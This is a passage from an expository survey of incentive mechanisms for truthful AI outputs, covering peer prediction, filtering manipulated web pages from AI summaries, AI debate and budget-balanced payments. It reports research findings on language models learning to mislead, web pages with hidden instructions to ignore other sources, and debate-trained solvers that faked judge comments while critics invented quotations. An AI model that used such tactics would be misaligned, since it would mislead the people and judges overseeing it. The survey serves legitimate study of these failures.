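The same pattern appeared with MisleadLM, a model whose creators reported that standard training on human feedback had taught it to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* challenges that report by rerunning one setting in which the model had gained reward without becoming more accurate. With a more realistic setup, the model's accuracy rose above 70%. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* concludes that the original result shows only that a faulty setup can produce a misleading model. MisleadLM may still be useful for testing a detector, but it's weaker evidence about the deception that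 normal training would produce.

The advantage of weak experts is also less regular than the explanation implies. When the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one scored higher on 78.5% of questions with a 360-million-parameter expert and on 80.3% with a 500-million-parameter expert. The figure fell to 44.3%, worse than chance, with a 3-billion-parameter expert, but was 74.1% with a 7-billion-parameter expert.

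### When wrong answers score higher

Scores can also be compared with whether each answer is correct, rather than whether its author was trying to deceive, as Qiu and colleagues did for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness for each size of expert or judge, and includes a method based on the consistency of answers.

| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
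|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.195 | 0.046 | −0.042 | −0.160 |
| Consistency | 0.041 | −0.023 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.151 |
| Judge | 0.035 | −0.014 | −0.024 | 0.120 | 0.185 | 0.238 |

With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction slightly outperformed a judge six times as large, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no label are systematically low. But this can't explain the negative correlations, and a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

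The explanation may be that the payment makes honesty the best strategy but doesn't necessarily reward right answers more than wrong ones. Suppose the source and the target are both right on 85% of questions, make the same mistake on 5%, and disagree on the other 10%, with each wrong on half of those. Each is then right 90% of the time. If the expert's predictions match these figures, a right answer from the source barely changes its prediction for the target, which was already likely to be right. An honest source earns 0.013 on average when its answer is right and 0.51 when its answer is wrong.

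Sources still do best by reporting honestly. A source that believes the right answer but reports the wrong one expects to lose 0.47, and one that believes the wrong answer but reports the right one expects to lose 0.27. But using the scores to choose between answers would often mean choosing the wrong one. Weak experts may avoid this problem because they have little idea which answer to expect.

Results also depend heavily on the subject. Qiu and colleagues averaged each model's scores and accuracy within each subject and found an overall correlation of 0.50 between the two. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A good result in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the score can be trusted on general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in science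 and mathematics, which would fit their second theorem. An expert may also find reasoning more useful than an isolated fact.

### How many participants can deceive

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant deceived, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three did. An answer earns points for predicting the other answers, many of which are false in groups with two or three deceivers.

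A much weaker expert, SmolLM-360M, coped better. Honest answers still scored higher when two participants deceived, and the results were mixed when three did.

The incentive depends more on whether one participant would lose by switching to deception while the others stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M, participants generally did lose by switching, even when most of the others were deceptive. The score can therefore be a sound incentive for honesty but a poor way to filter out deceivers, who can outscore honest participants because each participant has a different set of others to predict. An honest participant among three deceivers has only deceptive answers to predict, while each deceiver has one honest answer among its targets.

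Neither comparison covers participants that change their strategy together. Qiu and colleagues propose large, diverse groups as a defence, but in their slides they call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They have the same reservation about a second weakness, which is that an agent earns nothing for information nobody else has, because that information doesn't help predict the other agents.

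### Paying models for their verdicts

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply Kong's determinant payment to language models' judgments of answers. A generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answers questions, and three discriminators of similar size judge whether each answer is correct. One of the discriminators is also Qwen2.5-7B.

The questions come in batches of eight, and each discriminator earns the sum of its determinant payments with its two peers. The program then adjusts the probability π of each verdict according to

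$$\pi_{\text{new}}\propto \pi_{\text{old}}\,\exp(\lambda\,\nabla u),$$

where u is the expected payment, ∇u shows how it changes with each probability, and λ sets the size of the step. After ten rounds, the discriminators vote. The generator's reward depends on matching the majority.

To carry over Kong's guarantee, Chen and colleagues assume, among other things, that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is known. They defend this by noting that the discriminators work separately, but Kim and colleagues found that separate models can still share errors.

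Chen and colleagues also present a proof that these updates converge to a truthful equilibrium. It assumes that the discriminators stay close to honesty throughout and that each one's expected payment is a concave function of its strategy. The determinant payment doesn't meet the second condition. Let a be the probability that a discriminator says "correct" when it believes the answer is right, and b the probability when it believes the answer is wrong. With the other discriminators' strategies fixed, its expected payment is proportional to

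$$(a-b)^2,$$

which is convex. This shape can still favour honesty, because a discriminator with a greater than b gains by moving further towards a = 1 and b = 0. But one that starts with a below b gains by swapping its labels completely. Where the updates lead therefore depends on where the discriminators start.

The table compares accuracy after the updates with the accuracy of the best single discriminator before the updates and of the best of four other methods that also end in a vote. ARC-Easy is an easier companion to ARC-Challenge, and GPQA has very hard science questions.

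| Dataset | Best single discriminator before | Best other method | Vote after updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The vote gained between 1.4 and 8 percentage points over the best single discriminator. The 22.5% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Chen and colleagues also point out that their group of small models beat LLaMA-65B, which scored 56% on ARC-Challenge. But one of the small models scored 82.9% alone, so most of that difference comes from using newer models.

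It's unclear how much the determinant payment contributed, because the experiments don't include a version that pays the same discriminators for plain agreement. An example with eight ARC-Challenge questions also gives some reason for doubt. After the updates, two of the three discriminators approve every answer, so the majority does too. The majority is right about six answers, up from five, but it now accepts a wrong answer about Jupiter's moon Europa that it had rejected. A discriminator that approves everything earns zero under the determinant payment, so this isn't the truthful equilibrium, though one batch can't show how common this is.

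The models probably never responded to the payments. Chen and colleagues say the method requires no training, and the updates for each dataset took less than 20 seconds on an older graphics card. This suggests that the program extracts each model's verdict probabilities once and then adjusts the numbers. The payments would then guide an optimizer that combines these extracted probabilities, and would not make the models more honest on the next question.

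### Keeping manipulated pages out of a summary

Web pages can manipulate an AI-written search summary, for example by including hidden instructions to the model that writes it. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a user who asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and tell the model to ignore everything else.

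Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, scores the pages first and then writes the summary from those that pass a threshold. To score a page, it drafts a summary of the other pages and breaks this draft into short factual claims. Leaving the page out stops its author from choosing the claims it is tested on. A language model then decides whether the page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. In practice, the system saves computation by splitting the pages into two random groups and testing each group on claims from the other.

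The system scores these stances with a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance. The expected score of page i against page j is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\eta_i\eta_j,$$

where π is the share of claims that are true, α is the share that a page addresses, and η is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. If half the claims are true and two pages address all of them with η = 0.8, each expects 0.32. A page that reverses a quarter of its stances halves its own η and expects 0.16.

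Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,100 real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset and 1,299 questions from ClashEval, which tests how models handle conflicting information. Each question had seven sources written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four were faithful and detailed, one was correct but brief, one gave a false answer, and one gave a false answer along with hidden instructions. They also ran a small test on 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one inaccurate page per question. The table shows how often the final summary answered correctly.

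| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval | Real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize all sources | 25.1% | 15.6% | 46.3% |
| Prompt the model to use majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Keep only claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% | 65.9% |

The majority methods did badly even though five of the seven sources were right, probably because they still started from all seven, including the one with hidden instructions. Much of the new system's advantage may therefore come from removing whole pages before writing the summary. A simple agreement score might have removed the same pages, but the main experiments don't test this.

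In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues combined three truthful sources, one with hidden instructions and four that contradicted every claim. A majority-based score rated the four contradicting sources highest, and the resulting summaries were right 9.5% of the time. Truthful Text Summarization scored those four almost zero, and its summaries were right 74.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the correction for chance agreement is effective against sources that take the same stance on everything.

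However, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test, because the truthful sources averaged only about 0.03 and the original threshold would usually have removed them too. A fixed threshold can also fail when nobody lies, because 2π(1 − π) shrinks as more claims are true. If 95% of claims are true and honest pages with η = 0.8 each address 80% of them, their expected score is about 0.04, which is below the 0.06 threshold. Brevity also lowers scores. On Natural Questions, the correct but brief source averaged 0.039, compared with about 0.107 for the detailed ones.

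The system is also vulnerable to a majority of pages that make the same false claims. Suppose three honest pages have η = 0.8 and four dishonest ones have η = −0.8, with half the claims true and every page addressing all of them. The expected score is then −0.11 for each honest page and zero for each dishonest one. Jiang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the other pages are informative on average. They acknowledge that if ten sources say one thing and one says the opposite, their score provides no basis for favouring the one, and they suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation.

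### Room to lie below the threshold

Truthful Text Summarization guarantees less than its title suggests. Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, honesty becomes at least as good as any other strategy and strictly better than writing without checking the facts. But a page only needs to pass the threshold, so an author whose honest page would score well above it can include some lies and still pass. For example, a page that would average 0.107 could reverse about 22% of its stances and still average 0.06.

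For larger lies, they prove that honesty is better if the system tests enough claims. Suppose the aim is to stop pages from gaining more than a tenth of the value of inclusion by reversing half or more of their stances. At the average honest score they measured, 0.107, their formula requires about 4,700 claims, far more than a search summary contains. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer claims may be enough in practice.

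Jiang and colleagues also offer a rule without a threshold, where a page's chance of inclusion rises linearly with its score. Under this rule, honesty is strictly best with as few as three claims, provided the other pages are informative and inclusion is worth the effort of research. They kept the threshold in their experiments because good and bad sources formed clearly separate groups, and a gradual rule would sometimes include bad pages.

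Both rules assume that authors care only about being included. The owner of the amusement park presumably also cares about the summary's content, and might describe Paris accurately but lie about the weather. If the lie brings in enough visitors, it could be worth a slightly lower chance of inclusion.

The sources in these experiments were fixed texts, so no author responded to the score. The researchers simulated dishonesty by reversing a growing share of one source's stances, and that source's score fell steadily, as the formula implies. The experiments therefore support using the system as a filter, but whether it would make website owners more honest remains untested.

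### Choosing between peer prediction, a vote and a judge

Majority voting is much simpler, but it needs answers that can match exactly, so it can't rank long explanations. When only two models vote, any disagreement is a tie. Peer prediction can handle both cases. In the tests above, it also did better than voting against hidden instructions and against sources that contradicted everything, but like voting, it is weak when most participants report the same falsehood.

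The choice between peer prediction and a judge depends on which models the designer can trust. Qiu and colleagues' best expert had a correlation of 0.195 with correctness, while the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.238. A designer with a reliable judge about as capable as the participants should therefore probably use the judge. Peer prediction looks more useful when the participants are far more capable than any trusted model. Jiang and colleagues also argue against a judge because a model's own knowledge may be out of date on breaking news.

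Qiu and colleagues estimate that peer prediction takes 20 to 80 GPU hours to score two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions, while a judge takes 10 to 30 hours to score one, so the compute per model is similar. Jiang and colleagues estimate that their system costs about seven cents per search query, which could be expensive for a large search engine. They suggest running it on only a sample of queries and using the results to build up reputations.

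Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This seems essential, since the score's correlation with correctness ranged from 0.195 to −0.160 depending on the expert. The test questions should also come from the subject where the designer plans to use the score.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing an incentive in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, where they train several models together. The models answer a question one after another, and their combined final answer becomes the training target. The researchers measure how informative each earlier answer is about this target. They note that the combined answer is often more reliable than the individual ones. But if all the models make the same mistake, training on their combined answer will probably reinforce that mistake.

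## Does debate reward the truthful side?

Agents that are more capable than their judge can mislead it, which is one reason to consider peer prediction. Debate keeps the judge but has the agents help it by attacking each other's answers. In this *competitive debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the agent that convinces the judge wins. "Debate" can also mean a discussion without a judge, which has very different incentives. In *cooperative debate*, which Du and colleagues described in 2023, agents revise their answers after reading one another's. No agent wins, and there is usually no reward.

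### When lying loses

Competitive debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, which also leaves the two nothing to gain by colluding. Suppose the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and each debater chooses whether to defend the true answer or a false one. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance and expects 0. Let w be the probability that the judge sides with the truth when only one debater defends it. Against a truthful opponent, a liar expects 1 − 2w and an honest debater 0. Against a liar, an honest debater expects 2w − 1 and another liar 0. Honesty is therefore better by

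$$2w-1$$

whatever the opponent does. If w is 60%, honesty is a dominant strategy and worth an extra 0.2 points. If w is 45%, lying is dominant. The case for debate therefore depends on the assumption that it's harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

For debate to reward the truthful side, the judge has to favor that side on every type of question that debaters can learn to recognize, not just on average. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time because it catches every lie about arithmetic and none about history. Debaters that notice this will tell the truth about arithmetic and lie about history.

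### Flaws that nobody can find

A judge can decide a debate by checking one disputed point, without following the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which one agent writes a large change to a program and another reviews it for bugs. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, the first agent traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step. They end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed, which a person can check quickly.

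Debate can fail to reward the truthful side if the liar can hide the flaw in its argument from its opponent as well as from the judge. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and no fast method for that is known. It has to challenge a range at random and will probably pick a true claim. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose unplanned in early debate experiments.

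Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities turn out to be wrong in that direction and loses points if they are wrong in the other. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates.

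Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 points when that subclaim is true (nine times out of ten) and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its expected gain is zero, and it would also be zero if the prover said "too high". The estimator can still confidently reject the overall conclusion, because it knows one subclaim is false. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation, can find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth.

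An honest prover is guaranteed a positive expected payoff only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose the argument is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10. If the only available argument for a true answer is not stable enough, the prover loses. The protocol is therefore designed to reject some true answers rather than accept false ones.

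The guaranteed reward is also small. An honest prover expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256 of a point, which noise in training could easily hide. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The researchers corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. The theorem still assumes that the human judgment in the last round is right.

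### How often judges side with the truth

Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. As Carro and colleagues recount, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported that debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known technologies, and the results depended heavily on the judge.

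| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. People started below 50% because about half of them held a mistaken general belief about the topic. At 57.6%, honesty would be worth 0.15 points in the game above. Debaters would do slightly better by lying when Gemma is the judge. But the researchers assigned the sides, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would choose to lie.

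*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. That would favor the truth if models mostly believe true things. But when models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that matched the judge's persona rather than their own prior belief.

Rhetoric can further reduce the truthful side's advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect, even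 though participants earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. However, training debaters to win would also select for arguments that sway the judge.

A shift of 8.6 points would bring 57.6% down to 49%, where lying is the better strategy. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different tasks. A truthful debater could also use the same tricks, but then the payoff would reward both sides for rhetoric.

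Elasky and colleagues compared debate with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

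### Training debaters to win

These experiments didn't train debaters on their payoffs, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each answer eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards didn't use the correct answers.

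Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained comments impersonating the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The payoffs also overrode the prompts. When the researchers prompted the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end, because it lost a point for every point the solver gained. The game rewards the solver for being right, at least when the judge rules correctly, but it never rewards the critic for admitting that the solver is right. The critic's objections therefore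 don't honestly report what it believes, and the judge has to work out whether they are sound.

Judges sometimes decided badly. In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing long objections. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, critics invented quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

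The researchers tried to solve this problem by using known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned only slowly, although one trained just to classify solutions became accurate. A critic that can identify the right answer may therefore still fail to convince this judge.

### Why discussion alone doesn't raise average accuracy

Cooperative debate has no winner, so its agents have no obvious reason to mislead each other, but no particular reason to become more accurate either. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, in a simple model, they do not become more accurate.

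An agent's belief can be modeled as an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. Five identical agents answer this way, then each reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each. The share of right balls rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 40% if all are wrong. On average, three answers are right, which leaves nine right balls out of fifteen, still 60%.

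In general, suppose an urn has S balls, a share p of which are right, and the agent reads N answers that are each right with probability p. The expected share afterwards is

$$\frac{pS+pN}{S+N}=p.$$

The same calculation applies in every round, so more discussion doesn't change the expected share either. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

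A majority vote is more accurate than the individual agents. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, one round of discussion before the vote lowers that to 67.5%. Discussion exposes the agents to the same lucky or unlucky evidence, so their errors become more alike and cancel less often.

The model's agents count answers and ignore arguments, so it leaves out the main reason for having a discussion. If right answers came with more convincing reasons, agents would adopt them more often and accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers isn't enough to raise accuracy, but it doesn't rule out useful discussion. The theorem also assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as accurate as its own belief, which isn't true in every communication network.

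Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote without discussion on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small open model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

For Qwen, the vote's advantage comes entirely from two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, two rounds of debate in which every agent read every answer did as well as the vote or slightly better. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, debate 76% and a single agent 81%. Debate apparently made the answers worse there, which the theory that debate is neutral on average doesn't explain well. Llama's results fit the theory better, with the vote ahead on five of the seven benchmarks.

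### Giving more weight to confident agents

Discussion can raise expected accuracy if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to achieve this by using the agents' stated confidence. In the urn example, suppose each right answer adds 0.8 of a ball and each wrong one adds 0.5. After one round, the expected share of right balls rises from 60% to about 62.6%.

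This works only if confident answers are more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents with a reward for right answers and a logarithmic score on their stated confidence. Calibration error on hard questions fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama, which leaves a lot of miscalibration.

They also started each debate with a more varied set of answers, sampling ten and keeping five that differed as much as possible, instead of using five random ones. For Qwen, the share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91%. Much of that increase probably comes from sampling twice as many answers. Starting with a right answer also doesn't help unless the agents can recognize it.

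The table shows Qwen's accuracy on four of the benchmarks. The method in the third row starts from the same diverse answers as the one in the last row, but it rewards correct answers and not calibrated confidence. Comparing the two rows therefore shows what confidence adds.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 84.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 33.9% |
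| Vote | 90.8% | 80.8% | 76.4% | 33.5% |
| Diverse answers, training without confidence | 89.3% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 35.3% |
| Diverse answers, training with confidence | 93.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 36.1% |

Confidence added 0.8 to 5.2 points on these benchmarks. The full method beat the vote by 0.5 to 2.6 points, a modest gain given that it needs extra training and several rounds of discussion.

During training, the agents stopped responding to each other's reasoning and gave only a final answer. The original reward covered only an agent's own answer and confidence, so an agent had nothing to gain by explaining itself to the others. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". However, an agent could earn this reward by sounding engaged, without using anyone's argument.

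Confidence may also be a less reliable sign of sound reasoning in critics than in the agents they challenge. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one agent argued for an essay's score and another challenged its argument. The researchers tried to detect seriously flawed reasoning from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. This method scored 0.80 for the first agent but only 0.63 for the challenger, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

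### Giving in to the majority

Agents also influence each other in ways that have little to do with evidence. Carro and colleagues gave each Claude Sonnet 4 judge a true or false general belief in its prompt, then had panels of three judges discuss a debate they had just read. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

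Minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with a wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Minority judges with the right answer were also slightly more confident than those with a wrong one, so confidence alone didn't keep them from switching. The prompts had assigned these beliefs, and models might defend conclusions they reached themselves differently.

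The pattern reversed in seven-judge panels drawn from five models. Minority judges who were right gave in 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong corrected themselves 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Varying the models may therefore help more than adding rounds of discussion, though these judges also had different personas.

Discussion didn't help people in the same study. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. Discussion also didn't help in *SLMJury* (2026), where small models discussed whether an answer was correct. The best debating group scored 87.0%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

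### What payments could add to a discussion

If the correct answer eventually becomes known, the designer could reward agents for resisting a wrong majority by giving each one a proper score for its final forecast. An agent then lowers its expected score if it gives in just to fit in, but not if it changes its mind after a good argument.

However, scoring final forecasts doesn't reward agents for helping each other, as Zhu and colleagues' silent agents showed. The designer could also reward an agent for how much its message improves the others' forecasts. Suppose a message moves another agent from 40% to 70% on an answer that turns out to be right. That agent's Brier loss falls from 0.36 to 0.09, so the sender earns 0.27. If the answer is wrong, the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.49, and the sender loses 0.33. An agent with a good reason to disagree would then gain by explaining it, even if outnumbered.

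This payment rewards useful messages, but not necessarily honest ones. Suppose the sender believes the probability is 70%, and the listener starts at 40% and always moves halfway towards the number it hears. An honest message would bring the listener only to 55%. By claiming 100%, the sender brings it to 70%, the forecast the sender expects to score best. The listener ends up with a better forecast, but anyone who takes the message literally will be misled.

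Both payments also require someone to find out the right answer. If the designer instead pays agents for agreeing with the final majority, agents in a correct minority earn more by switching to the majority's answer, so the payment reinforces the conformity it was meant to prevent.

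## Who pays for truthful reports?

Someone has to fund the payments that make honesty worthwhile. The organiser would prefer that the agents fund one another, so that gains and losses cancel. Economists have proved that when agents report preferences, this generally means giving up something else, such as the best decision, dominant-strategy honesty or voluntary participation. When agents report forecasts, a simple formula balances the budget exactly, but the weaker forecasters pay the stronger ones.

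### Why VCG payments leave money over

In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 pays 3 and nobody receives it. Sharing the 3 equally among the three agents would give agent 2 a reason to exaggerate. It could claim that option B is worth 7 to it instead of 5. Option A would still win, but the total charges would rise from 3 to 6 and agent 2's share from 1 to 2.

VCG belongs to a wider family called *Groves mechanisms*. They choose the same option x* as VCG and pay agent i

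$$\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*)-h_i(v_{-i}),$$

where hᵢ can be any function of the other agents' reports. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every mechanism that always picks the best option and makes honesty a dominant strategy has this form. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to narrower sets of possible preferences, provided they are "smoothly connected", as any convex set is. He also gave an example with a disconnected set where other payments work.

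A designer who wants balance must therefore find functions hᵢ that make the payments cancel. To see why this fails, suppose two agents may each value a project at anything from −2 to 1, and the project goes ahead if the total is positive. Let a₁ be the value of −h₁ when agent 2 reports 1, and b₁ its value when agent 2 reports −2. Define a₂ and b₂ in the same way, using −h₂ and agent 1's reports.

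If both agents report 1, the project goes ahead and each also receives the other's value of 1, so balance requires a₁ + a₂ = −2. In the other three combinations of 1 and −2, the project doesn't go ahead, so balance requires b₁ + b₂ = 0, a₁ + b₂ = 0 and b₁ + a₂ = 0. The first two equations imply all four numbers add up to −2, but the last two imply they add up to 0.

Green and Laffont (1979) write in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that several economists proved versions of this impossibility in the mid-1970s. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) mention an exception for certain quadratic preferences.

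### Refunding part of the surplus

The organiser can still return some of the money if no agent can influence its own refund. Suppose four agents bid 10, 8, 6 and 4 for an hour on a shared computer, and the highest bidder pays 8. Bailey and Cavallo independently developed a rule that gives each agent a quarter of the smallest revenue the auction could have raised given the other agents' bids. For the agents that bid 10 and 8, the smallest possible revenue is 6, so each gets 1.5. For the other two it is 8, so each gets 2. The refunds total 7, which leaves a surplus of 1.

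The rule never causes a deficit, because no agent's refund can exceed a quarter of the actual revenue. With n bidders for one item, it returns at least 1 − 2/n of the revenue, or 90% with twenty bidders. For auctions of several identical items, Guo and Conitzer designed a refund that returns the largest possible share in the worst case. More recently, researchers have searched for refund formulas by computer, and *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to do this.

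Refunds are much less useful when a group chooses one answer from a list. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) cites a proof by Hervé Moulin for choices among finitely many options that cost nothing to carry out. Moulin showed that any Groves mechanism that avoids deficits and leaves the agents with more in total than VCG in some cases must leave them with less in others. In the example with a surplus of 3, any of the three agents could have brought the total charges down to zero by claiming a very high value for one option, so Bailey and Cavallo's rule refunds nothing.

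Accepting a slightly worse decision can solve the problem for a single item. In *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, Mishra and Sharma (2016) describe an auction that balances its budget exactly, makes honesty a dominant strategy, and leaves no agent worse off for taking part. With at least 14 agents, the one who values the item most gets it more than 99% of the time.

Another solution is to give the surplus to somebody who has no say in the decision. But an organiser who keeps it may be tempted to cheat. In the auction for computer time, the organiser could raise the price from 8 to 9 by inventing a bid of 9.

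### Exact balance, if nobody can leave

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet achieve exact balance by settling for honesty as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Let gᵢ be the total value that the other agents can expect from the decision given agent i's report, averaged over everything they might report themselves. Agent i receives

$$t_i=g_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j.$$

The other n − 1 agents each pay an equal share of agent i's gᵢ, so the payments sum to zero. An agent's own report affects its payment only through gᵢ, so if the others are honest, an honest report is best for the same reason as under VCG.

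The basic version requires the designer to know what the agents believe about one another. It also requires that an agent can infer nothing about the others' preferences from its own, a condition d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call very restrictive. They prove that a weaker condition is enough when each agent has finitely many possible preferences. But Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, finds that efficiency and budget balance conflict with even a weak requirement that the mechanism be robust to what agents believe.

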